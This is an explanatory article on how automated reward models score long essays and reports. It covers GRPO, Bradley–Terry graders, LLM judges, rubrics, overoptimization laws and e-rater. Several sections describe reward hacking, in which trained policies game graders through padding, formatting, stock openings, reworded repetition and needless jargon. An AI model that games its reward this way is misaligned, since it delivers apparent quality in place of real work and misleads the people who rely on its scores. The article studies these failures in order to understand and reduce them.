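# Reward models for long-form writing and the risk of rewarding surface features over argument

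## Reward models, long texts and the difference between form and argument

A reward model is an automated grader whose score serves as the training signal for a language model. The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks the next action, which here is the next piece of text. Researchers first used reward models to train language models on summaries, short answers and chat replies, and now also use them for essays, research reports and other texts that run to thousands of words. Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so the policy learns to argue well if good arguments earn high scores. If the score depends mostly on length, headings and clean grammar, and barely differs between sound and weak arguments, the policy learns to produce those surface features instead.

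### How a score changes a model

Training repeats a short cycle. The policy receives a prompt, such as "Should towns abolish bus fares?", and writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The grader, which may be a model trained on people's choices between texts or a general-purpose language model with marking instructions, gives each answer a number. The training algorithm then uses only these scores, not the reasons behind them, to make the wording of high-scoring answers a little more probable and the wording of low-scoring answers a little less.

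A common algorithm for the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in work on mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of the group. If the policy writes $G$ answers to one prompt and the grader gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

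$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (their typical distance from the mean). Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give small differences in score as much weight as large ones. If four essays score 60, 70, 70 and 80, the mean is 70, the standard deviation is about 7.1, and the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. If they score 69, 70, 70 and 71, the advantages are the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, since a smaller spread within the group means larger advantages for a given difference in score. So if four essays argue equally well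 and the grader gives one of them an extra point for its subheadings, that point alone determines the update for that prompt, and the update is as large as if the gap had been ten points.

GRPO in its basic form also gives every token of an answer (a token is a word or part of a word) the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, each up to 1,024 tokens long. A long report can be ten times that length and still get a single score, so its best and worst paragraphs are rewarded equally. Some of this averages out over many samples, but only if a bad paragraph lowers the grader's score. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant that scores each reasoning step separately. That suits a proof better than an essay, where it is often unclear where a step ends.

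### Why an essay has no answer key

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a rule that compares the model's boxed final answer to a maths problem with the known result, and a compiler that runs test cases on its programs. Creative writing has no known result to compare with, so a trained reward model has to score the text from the question and the answer alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that dependable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing. The difficulty has persisted, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) observes that models optimized without a verifier tend to produce fluent text of low quality, which people have taken to calling "AI slop".

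Essays are hard to score against a fixed standard, partly because two good essays on one question may share neither a conclusion nor a single sentence. The qualities of an essay also depend on one another, a point *Writer-R1* (2026) makes in contrasting writing with maths and code. An example that helps one argument can be padding in another. Human markers don't provide a fixed standard either. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) points out that marks vary between raters, and even for the same rater on different occasions. The study itself has to treat a consensus of human scores as the truth, for lack of a better measure.

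Length makes the grader's job harder in two ways. An error in one sentence can ruin a long report, so the grader has to read all of it closely. The grader also has to judge whether the whole report is coherent. Section two may contradict section six even though each reads well alone, and the grader can only find the contradiction by comparing them.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested whether graders notice a false or harmful statement in a long text. They made two versions of texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, one with such a statement inserted and one with a true or harmless counterpart in the same place, and checked whether a grader preferred the clean version. GPT-4o did worse as the texts grew longer, and worse still when the error was in the middle. A classifier (a reward model that outputs only a number) was less affected by length, but it caught errors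 near the end more readily than early ones. The test covered only these two graders, both from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current models.

There is some reason to think that the strongest models stay accurate as texts get longer. *LongRM* (2025) found that every reward model it tested fell below 50% accuracy, no better than guessing between two answers, once the context reached 4,000 tokens. However, in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, while a small model dropped from 78% to 44%. But "context" here means the material that comes with the question, and finding the relevant page in a long file is a different task from judging a long answer.

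The best evidence on long answers comes from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which uses texts averaging about 9,250 tokens with expert judgements. Across 32 combinations of model and judging method, mean agreement with the experts was 0.564. The best combination, which gave the judge a reference text, reached 0.674. The paper's comparison with a chance level of 0.5 somewhat understates the judges' performance, because a predicted tie counted as wrong unless the experts had also tied the texts, and so did any case where the text overflowed the judge's input limit. Even so, agreement is low for a signal that might be used for training. Length alone doesn't explain this, since accuracy fell as texts got longer on three of the six datasets but showed no such trend on the other three.

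### Form and argument

Distinguishing surface features from substantive argument makes it easier to see what the judges miss. A surface feature is a property that a reader can detect without following the reasoning, such as length, headings, spelling, vocabulary or citation format. Substantive argument is everything that gives a reader grounds to accept the conclusion: the claims, reasons and evidence, the inferences that connect them, and the answers to objections. Here are two invented paragraphs for the same thesis, that a town should make its buses free.

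> Fare-free public transport is one of the most compelling opportunities available to the modern town. By removing barriers to participation, it strengthens communities, supports local economies and advances environmental goals. Moreover, research has consistently shown that investment in shared infrastructure yields lasting benefits for residents of every background. While challenges undoubtedly remain, a thoughtful and collaborative approach can ensure that no one is left behind.

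> The town should stop charging for the bus. Fares bring in £400,000 a year, but ticket machines, inspectors and card fees cost £250,000, so the town would give up £150,000. Most buses run two-thirds empty, so extra passengers would cost almost nothing except on the school run, when the buses are already full. Two more buses at that hour would cost £90,000, bringing the total to £240,000, or £8 per household. A household that never takes the bus would lose that £8, while someone who goes into town and back once a week would save about £200.

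The polished paragraph reads just as well if "a new public library" replaces "fare-free public transport", which is a fair sign that it contains no argument about buses. The plain paragraph has a comma splice and hardly a graceful sentence, but a reader can dispute its argument. For example, if collecting fares costs £50,000 rather than £250,000, the bill rises to £440,000 and the case weakens. The plain paragraph also identifies who loses. A grader that judged by vocabulary, transitions and correct punctuation would always prefer the polished paragraph.

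Chen and colleagues describe a real case of this. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens and explained the general syntax of two chemistry programs at length, but gave the orientation problem only a few sentences. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues picked this single case as an illustration, so it can't show how often this happens.

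Writing teachers have used a related distinction for decades. Mackiewicz and Thompson's *The Global-Local Dualism in Writing Center Studies* traces the terms "higher-order concerns" and "lower-order concerns" in tutoring to a 1984 guide by Thomas Reigstad and Donald McAndrew. The higher-order concerns were thesis or focus, voice or tone, organization, and development. The lower-order concerns dealt with units of a sentence or less: sentence structure, punctuation, usage, and spelling. Tutors were to start with the higher-order concerns because, as Bean notes in *Save Time by Making One-on-One Conferences as Efficient as Possible*, there is little point in correcting the comma splices in a paragraph that needs rethinking from scratch. Kucia and colleagues have applied the terms to automated scoring, with content, organization, and cohesion as higher-order concerns and vocabulary, syntax, grammar,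 and conventions as lower-order ones.

The distinction between higher-order and lower-order concerns doesn't exactly match the one between surface features and substantive argument. Organization is a higher-order concern, but headings are a surface feature, and a text can have tidy headings even if its sections are in no sensible order. Word choice is a lower-order concern, yet one word can change a thesis. Mackiewicz and Thompson give the example of a student whose paper called imperialism and colonialism "unhealthy ideologies". The tutor suggested "social structures" instead, and the student liked it, but the change gave the paper a different subject.

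So form matters to readers. A report without headings is hard to use, and bad enough grammar hides the reasoning altogether. Errors of form can also be errors of thought, or at least signs that the writer is thinking. Mackiewicz and Thompson cite the writing scholar Kavadlo, who argued that comma splices often show a student struggling to weigh contrasting ideas. The splice in the bus paragraph is a small example of this, because it leaves out "so", the word that would state the inference.

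Form and quality also tend to be correlated, though it's hard to say how closely. In the writing portion of *Long-form RewardBench*, the preferred texts average 2,779 tokens and the rejected ones 2,090. Huang and colleagues suggest that longer answers often hold more useful information, which is plausible. But Chen and colleagues object that language models chose most of the preferred texts in that benchmark, so the gap may partly reflect the models' bias towards longer texts. Form can influence human judgement too. According to Mackiewicz and Thompson, Braddock and his co-authors noticed in the early 1960s that raters let their impression of grammar and mechanics affect the whole mark.

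### When the score and the quality part company

A grader that relies on surface features can do tolerably well on texts that weren't written to earn a high score from it. People who reason carefully often punctuate carefully too, so punctuation is a useful sign of careful reasoning. Training a policy against the grader removes this connection, because the policy can produce perfect punctuation without the reasoning and the grader still rewards it.

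This is generally called reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls. It requires no intention to cheat, because the algorithm makes high-scoring text more probable and some high-scoring text is bad. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it with two functions. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true quality of text $y$ as a response to prompt $x$, which nobody can observe directly, and let $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ be the proxy score used in its place. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards texts with high $\tilde{r}$ but worse $r^*$. The two mostly rise together early in training. Later, the policy produces kinds of text that were rare in the grader's training data, and verbosity or formatting can dominate the scores of these texts. Wang and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's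 law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic measurement of how true quality falls when a policy is optimized too far against a reward model. Asking people to judge quality at every step would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

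The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. For the simplest method of optimization, writing $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy likes best, the curve was

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

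where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, for instance on its size. This is a parabola. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the entire gain has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a different formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, with the same rise and fall.

The fall in the gold score is surprising. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, optimizing it would waste some effort on the noise, but the gold score would keep rising slowly. Gao and colleagues note that a decline means either that the noise is not well behaved or that something else is going on. A grader that credits padding could cause such a decline, since each added paragraph of padding raises the proxy score and makes the text worse.

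Larger proxy models and more training labels gave better gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance and had much the same effect as stopping training early. These results come from GPT-3-era models following general instructions, with a model used in place of human judgement, so the numbers do not transfer to essays.

The basic picture has held up in newer experiments. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and asked how far one can safely optimize given the amount of preference data. Their answer is that the attainable gain grows roughly as

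$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Beyond about $K = \log M$, further optimization buys nothing and risks doing harm. The logarithm makes this a hard bargain. To double the useful $K$, one has to square the number of comparisons, and the gain then rises by only about 40%.

For writing, where careful comparisons take an expert's time, that is a reason to stop training early. *DeepSeek-R1* took roughly this approach on tasks without a reliable reward signal, where it relied on human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only some hundreds of steps.

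## How automated graders turn a long text into a reward

How long training can safely run depends on which features of a text affect the grader's score, which in turn depends on how the grader computes it. Every grader takes a prompt and a text and returns a single number. Some graders learn to score from people's choices between texts. Others prompt a language model to give a score or to check the text against each item in a rubric. Some training systems add several rewards together.

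### Learning a score from pairs of texts

People find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to say whether an essay deserves 7 or 8 out of 10, so a common kind of reward model learns from pairs. Annotators read two answers to a prompt $x$ and mark one as preferred, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$. Developers then take a language model, give it an output layer that returns a single number $r(x,y)$ instead of the next word, and adjust the model until preferred texts tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. Huang and colleagues call the result a classifier.

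The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons, turns the two numbers into a probability:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50% that a reader prefers $y_w$. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes the loss

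$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. If the preferred essay leads by 3, the loss is about 0.05. If it trails by 3, the loss is about 3.05, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong drive most of the learning.

The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the two texts' scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. This is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. The bigger problem is that the data record which text the annotator chose but not why. Suppose annotators preferred an essay because it answered the main objection, and that essay was also longer. The model can lower its loss by rewarding either feature, and length is much easier to detect. It can learn the difference only from pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter text.

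In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against a Bradley–Terry grader with 3 billion parameters and about 80,000 training examples. The grader's rewards often followed length more closely than content. GPT-4 gave this policy an average of 3.99 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.98 for a policy trained against a different grader, but human raters found the first policy's answers long and verbose. The reference answers averaged only 185 words, so padding presumably offered less benefit than it would in a report.

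### Prompting a language model for a verdict

An LLM judge needs no preference pairs of its own. The simplest version puts the question, the text and some marking instructions into a prompt, asks for a mark from 1 to 10, and rescales it to between 0 and 1. The judge can also write an assessment before giving the mark, which in principle lets it work through the text's reasoning in a way a classifier cannot.

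Whole-number marks are coarse. If a judge gives an 8 to all sixteen answers to a prompt, every advantage in GRPO is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Averaging marks on several criteria produces more possible values, and so does comparing the answer with a reference text. Li and colleagues built a small grader, PrefBERT, that compares answers with a reference. It has 150 million parameters, takes the reference and the new answer as one string, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5.

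Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, dropped the mark altogether. Their judge, Qwen-Plus, reads the policy's text next to a reference and decides which is better. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy's text wins} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the two tie} \\ 0 & \text{if the reference wins} \end{cases}$$

LLM judges tend to favour whichever text they read first. The usual correction is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped, which doubles the number of judge calls. Lei and colleagues ran each comparison once and always put the policy's text second, so the bias counted against the policy. They describe this as added pressure to write better. The policy probably loses some close comparisons as a result, but the bias applies to every text it writes.

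The strength of the reference matters more than its position. A policy soon beats a weak reference every time, so all its texts get a reward of 1, while nearly all of them get 0 against a very strong reference. Lei and colleagues therefore collected several references for each prompt, written by four stronger models and by the policy itself before training, and sorted them by quality. Training started with the weakest reference for each prompt and moved to a slightly better one each time the policy won.

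The main evaluation used WritingBench, a set of about 1,200 writing prompts, with responses scored by a 7-billion-parameter model. The policy scored 83.71 before training. Training with the best available reference for every prompt from the start lowered the score to 82.51, while using Qwen-Plus references throughout raised it to 86.98. The full method, which uses progressively better references, reached 87.23, compared with 86.51 for the same data without a schedule.

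Lei and colleagues also trained a policy on ordinary scores, without comparisons, and it reached only 84.50, against 86.98 for the pairwise policy. They take the gap as evidence for pairwise judging. They may be right, but the pairwise judge had a reference text and the other judge did not, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of comparing from the benefit of having a good text to refer to.

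The judge's verdicts agreed with human ones at a rate of 0.75. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 0.82, but at roughly ten times the price, and a training run needs many verdicts. Judging one run with Qwen-Plus cost about $54. For half the training prompts, the judge was instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to disregard length, and to treat severe repetition as a loss. The listed qualities did not include whether the conclusion follows from the reasons, although a judge might count that under accuracy or depth.

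### Checking a rubric item by item

A rubric breaks the overall verdict into smaller ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A verifier, GPT-4o-mini, reads the text once for each criterion and answers yes or no. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the text meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

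Here $c_j$ is 1 if text $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, and $k$ is the number of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues used fixed weights for four categories of criteria: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are faults to avoid.

Take the two paragraphs about free buses again, with an invented rubric:

- Essential (1.0): gives the net cost of abolishing fares.
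- Important (0.7): identifies who would lose.
- Optional (0.3): uses a subheading.
- Pitfall (0.9): avoids made-up statistics.

The weights add up to 2.9. The plain paragraph, if its figures are genuine, meets every criterion except the subheading and scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. The polished paragraph, with a subheading added, meets only the last two criteria and scores 1.2/2.9, or 0.41. A blank page scores 0.31 because it contains no made-up statistics.

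The blank page gets a positive score because Gunjal and colleagues phrased pitfalls positively, so avoiding a fault adds to the score. Their formula allows any real number as a weight, so one criterion could instead be "contains made-up statistics", with a weight of −0.9. If the score is still divided by the sum of all the weights, which is now 1.1, the plain paragraph gets 1.7/1.1, or 1.55, which is above the intended maximum of 1. Dividing by the sum of the positive weights alone, 2.0, gives it 0.85. The blank page then gets 0, and a text that contains made-up statistics and meets no other criterion gets −0.45.

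A rubric can reward the absence of a fault or penalize its presence. The two are equivalent for GRPO if the verifier answers both phrasings consistently and negative totals are not clipped at zero. For a criterion with weight $w$, rewarding absence contributes $w(1-c) = w - wc$, where $c$ is 1 if the fault is present and 0 otherwise, while penalizing presence contributes $-wc$. The totals differ by the constant $w$, and the scores' denominators differ by a constant factor. GRPO removes both differences when it normalizes rewards within the group. The choice still matters to anyone who reads the score as a grade.

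Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 in science. The policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote sixteen answers to each prompt. The researchers compared the weighted sum with holistic scoring guided by the same analytic rubric, in which the judge sees all the criteria and their categories at once and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. The holistic method did best overall. The researchers conclude that fixed weighted sums give more control but "can be brittle", and leave the choice to practitioners. A generic rubric, which applied criteria such as "response is concise" to every prompt, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

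In one set of results, giving the judge a reference answer or a rubric helped by about the same amount, and a rubric based on a reference answer helped more. The policies were tested on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. A policy trained on ratings from a judge given neither scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. Rubrics based on reference answers reached 35.9%, about the same as rubrics written by people (34.8%).

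In a separate test that involved no training, rubrics made judges of every size better at telling good medical answers from deliberately spoiled ones. The smallest judges improved most, perhaps because the hard part for a small model is identifying what to check.

It's less clear how well checklists work for essays. An expert can list the facts that a good answer about chest pain should contain, or the topics that an essay on bus fares should cover. But "the argument is sound" is a poor checklist item, because judging it takes as much work as judging the essay. Yes-or-no answers also lose detail. A criterion such as "answers the main objection" gives the same credit for a one-line dismissal as for a full reply.

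*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a more general formula for the reward, in which each criterion gets a graded score instead of a 0 or 1. According to Shan and Shao, yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, written critiques can express much more but are hard to turn into a number, and criteria with several described levels fall in between. They also point out that a rubric written for one prompt can fail because of either the model that writes the criteria or the model that checks them.

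### Combining several rewards

A system can also use a separate grader for each desired quality. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens, with separate rewards for length, format and writing quality.

The length reward needs a target. Another language model reads the prompt and estimates a suitable range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. If $\ell$ is the length of the text, $L_{\text{lower}}$ and $L_{\text{upper}}$ the ends of the range and $L_{\text{max}}$ the maximum length, then

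$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_{\text{lower}} \le \ell \le L_{\text{upper}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\ell}{L_{\text{lower}}} & \text{if } \ell < L_{\text{lower}} \\[8pt] \dfrac{L_{\text{max}} - \ell}{L_{\text{max}} - L_{\text{upper}}} & \text{if } \ell > L_{\text{upper}} \end{cases}$$

If the target range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, the formula gives a 1,350-word text a reward of 0.5. It also penalizes texts longer than 3,300 words, unlike a reward model that has learned to score longer texts higher.

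The format reward checks that the output consists of one planning section followed by one section with the finished text, and it penalizes passages that repeat each other. Wu and colleagues added the repetition penalty because a policy can easily reach a length target by writing almost the same paragraph several times. The writing reward comes from a 72-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model trained on human choices between answers to writing prompts. It is meant to capture overall quality, including fluency, coherence and helpfulness.

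These rewards come in different units. The length reward runs from 0 to 1, while a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed range, so a plain average could leave the outcome to whichever reward has the largest numbers. Wu and colleagues therefore normalize each reward within the group of answers to the same prompt, compute a separate advantage for each, and average the three:

$$A = \frac{A_{\text{writing}} + A_{\text{length}} + A_{\text{format}}}{3}$$

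This solves the problem of units but creates another, as an invented example shows. Four essays, all with the right format, have writing scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3. The first three are within the length range. The fourth, the best written, has 2,646 words, 54 short of the minimum, so its length reward is 0.98.

| Essay | Writing score | Length reward | Writing advantage | Length advantage | Final advantage |
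|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.00 | −1.41 | +0.58 | −0.28 |
| Second | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.19 |
| Third | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.19 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0.98 | +1.41 | −1.73 | −0.11 |

Training would make the best essay less likely because it is 54 words short. Normalization gives each reward the same influence, whether the texts differ on it slightly or a lot. The larger groups used in practice can weaken this effect but don't remove it.

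None of the three rewards checks facts, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the writing reward is not meant to cover factuality in detail. A fluent report of the right length with invented figures can therefore score as well as an accurate one, unless the annotators behind the writing reward caught such errors.

They also describe how the policy exploited the rewards they did have. It began using stock openings such as "Early morning..." because these scored well on the writing reward. It met length targets by repeating itself in different words, which the overlap check missed, and it added sophisticated-sounding terms that the text didn't need. Further checks reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

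The trained model still wrote better than before by most measures in the paper. Human annotators preferred it to two much larger models, and it scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55. But the WritingBench score comes from another automated grader, and Wu and colleagues warn that such a small grader may be vulnerable to tricks of wording. When Lei and colleagues tested the same model on WritingBench, it scored 82.92 out of 100, slightly below their starting model's 83.71. That starting model has less than a quarter of the parameters and had been trained only to imitate examples, though the examples came from WritingBench's own training set.

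### How often graders pick the better text

The main test in Long-form RewardBench gives a grader four answers to the same prompt, one of which is better than the other three. The grader succeeds only if it puts that answer clearly first, so guessing would work 25% of the time. For mathematical reasoning, Huang and colleagues could not easily find three wrong answers for every right one, so the grader chooses between two answers and guessing would work 50% of the time.

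A classifier with only 3 billion parameters had the best overall score, 74.9%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, used as judges, scored within a point of it. On the writing portion, the best grader was a classifier with 70 billion parameters. It scored 83.1%, failing on about one prompt in six. All these graders date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well do better.

A high score on the writing portion means agreement with two other language models, because no human chose the preferred texts. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt with weights totaling 10, marked the answers on each criterion and added up the marks. Huang and colleagues then picked an answer at random along with three that had lower totals, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the first answer better than each of the others.

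Even GPT-4o often disagreed with labels that had started from its own scores. When asked to pick the best of four writing answers directly, it chose the preferred one only 56.9% of the time. Some of the disagreement may arise because scoring an answer against weighted criteria is a different task from choosing among four.

The preferred writing texts are also about a third longer on average, which Huang and colleagues defend by arguing that detail has value in a long answer. Testing a rule that always picks the longest of the four texts would show how much of the 83.1% a grader could get from length alone.

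Judges did much worse when they scored each text separately than when they saw all four and selected one. On the writing portion, GPT-4.1 fell from 78.1% to 62.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 72.2% to 36.9%. The drop comes mainly from judges giving the best text the same score as another, which the benchmark counts as a failure. That rule is harsh, but ties also matter in training, because GRPO needs a score for every text and reinforces two texts with the same score equally, however different they are. Classifiers rarely have this problem because their decimal scores almost never coincide.

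The reasoning portion comes closest to testing whether a grader can tell a sound argument from an unsound one, because each wrong solution contains a real mistake. Huang and colleagues report that classifiers stay at around 70% there while judges exceed 90%, and they attribute this to the judges' ability to reason in writing before answering. Their figures only partly support this. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2%, but the other five judges they list scored between 70% and 80%, and the best classifier reached 78.7%. Reasoning in writing may therefore help a good deal, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge will detect the mistake.

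GPT-4o had trouble with longer texts in the hidden-error test even though Huang and colleagues inserted more material into them, at a rate of one insertion per 1,000 tokens. Its trouble therefore can't be explained by a single error being a smaller part of a longer text. The classifier was weak on early errors, and they suggest that its training data explains this. In a preference pair, the prompt comes first and is the same for both texts, so a classifier may learn to give more weight to the later part. If so, a false premise in a report's introduction could lower the reward less than a false remark near the end, although the whole argument may depend on the premise.

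### Testing and training graders on stated requirements

A benchmark can avoid depending on a model's opinion of which text is better by using texts whose order of quality is known in advance. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this with W²Bench, called WEval in the preprint. It starts with a writing prompt with five specific requirements, covering things such as content, style, format and length. DeepSeek-R1 answers the full prompt, then versions with one, two, three and four of the requirements removed. Measured against the full prompt, each answer should be worse than the one before. The grader has to rank all five.

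Guessing would produce the complete order less than 1% of the time. Human annotators produced it 79.4% of the time, which suggests that the intended order is mostly right but not always apparent. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes meets a requirement by accident, for example by writing 800 words without being asked to.

Graders differed widely on this test. Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge, got the complete order right in 78.7% of cases, and its 7-billion-parameter version did so in 60.9%. An 8-billion-parameter classifier from the Skywork family did so in only 32.9%, although it had picked the best text for 74.5% of the writing prompts in Long-form RewardBench. A grader can evidently be fairly good at recognizing which text looks better overall but poor at detecting which instructions a text does not follow.

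The same trick produces training data for a better grader. In Ren and colleagues' method, WRL, the preferred text answers the full prompt and the rejected text answers a version with some requirements removed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and it got the complete order right in 78.0% of cases, about as often as the judge ten times its size. The annotators' unstated reasons are no longer a problem, because the prompts for the two texts differ only in the missing requirements.

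Ren and colleagues then used this grader to train a policy of the same size with GRPO on about 13,000 writing prompts. The policy's WritingBench score rose from 57.0 to 64.4, compared with 62.1 using an untrained 7-billion-parameter judge and 61.2 using a Skywork classifier. The three graders came out in the same order as in the ranking test, which suggests that the test predicts how useful a grader will be in training, though three graders are too few to be sure.

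All of this concerns whether a text does what the prompt asked. In one of the paper's examples, the better response breaks a length limit, while the worse one also lacks a rhetorical question, a numbered list and a required closing sentence. A user who asked for those things will be annoyed not to get them. But the same model writes all five answers, so the quality of the reasoning stays roughly constant while the number of requirements changes. A grader could therefore rank every set correctly without being able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

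## Which surface features graders have rewarded

To test directly what a grader rewards, researchers can change a text's surface features, leave its argument alone and see whether the score changes. Comparing the average scores of long and short essays can't show whether a grader rewards length itself, because longer essays are often better. A writer with several good reasons needs more room than a writer with one. Researchers ran roughly this kind of controlled test on essay-scoring software well before anyone used a language model as a judge, and the company behind the best-known program ran one of the most damaging tests.

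### Measurable substitutes for quality

Ellis Page, a former English teacher at the University of Connecticut, began developing a program called Project Essay Grade in 1964. Computers at the time could not tell whether a writer had chosen the right word, so in a 1966 article Page distinguished a "trin", an intrinsic quality that readers care about, from a "prox", a measurable quantity that approximates it (quoted in Les Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, 2020). Good diction was a trin, and its prox was the proportion of an essay's words that were not on a list of common words, because people with better diction probably use rarer words.

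To turn proxes into a score, people first marked a set of essays and the computer measured each essay's proxes, $x_1, \dots, x_k$. Regression, a standard statistical method, then found the weights that best reproduced the human marks:

$$\hat{s} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

A positive weight means that, among these essays and with the other proxes equal, more of that prox went with higher marks. It doesn't mean that the markers liked the prox, or that adding more of it would improve an essay. This limitation doesn't matter to an examiner who only wants to predict the marks of students who don't know about the proxes, and the predictions were good. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) reports that Page showed as early as 1966 that his automated rater was indistinguishable from human ones.

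Average word length is an easy proxy to try on the two bus paragraphs. Excluding figures, it is 6.3 letters in the polished paragraph and 4.3 in the plain one. A program that had learned to associate long words with good marks would therefore favour the polished paragraph, whatever either was about.

### What e-rater counted

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, has used the essay-scoring program e-rater since 1999. The first version used more than 60 features, while the second, which Attali and Burstein describe, used ten.

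| Features | What the program measured |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (4) | The rate of errors and stylistic faults per word |
| Organization (1) | How many parts of a five-paragraph essay were present |
| Development (1) | The average length of those parts |
| Lexical complexity (2) | The rarity of the words and their average length |
| Prompt-specific vocabulary (2) | How closely the words matched those of essays already marked on the same prompt |

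E-rater put the ten values on a common scale, took a weighted average and converted it to a mark from 1 to 6. Organization and development generally had the largest weights. In the model for seventh-grade essays, they had 33% and 20% of the weight, together more than the other eight features combined. For TOEFL essays, organization had 22%. The two features for prompt-specific vocabulary, the only ones that depended on the topic, together averaged 15%.

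The organization feature measured essays against a structure of an introduction, three main points with a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion. A missing part lowered the feature's value, but a fourth main point didn't raise it. Software trained on annotated essays classified sentences as main points or support. None of the ten features checked whether a supporting idea supported its main point, so an irrelevant or false one could count as much as a good one.

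Attali and Burstein tried to keep the features independent of length, which is why they divided the number of errors by the number of words. But they also added one to every count, so that error-free essays wouldn't pile up at zero. For an essay with $e$ errors and $n$ words, the resulting value is

$$\log\frac{e+1}{n}$$

and a lower value is better. A flawless essay of 200 words gets $\log(0.005)$, the same as an essay of 400 words with one error. A flawless essay of 400 words gets $\log(0.0025)$, so a writer who avoids errors can improve the value simply by writing more.

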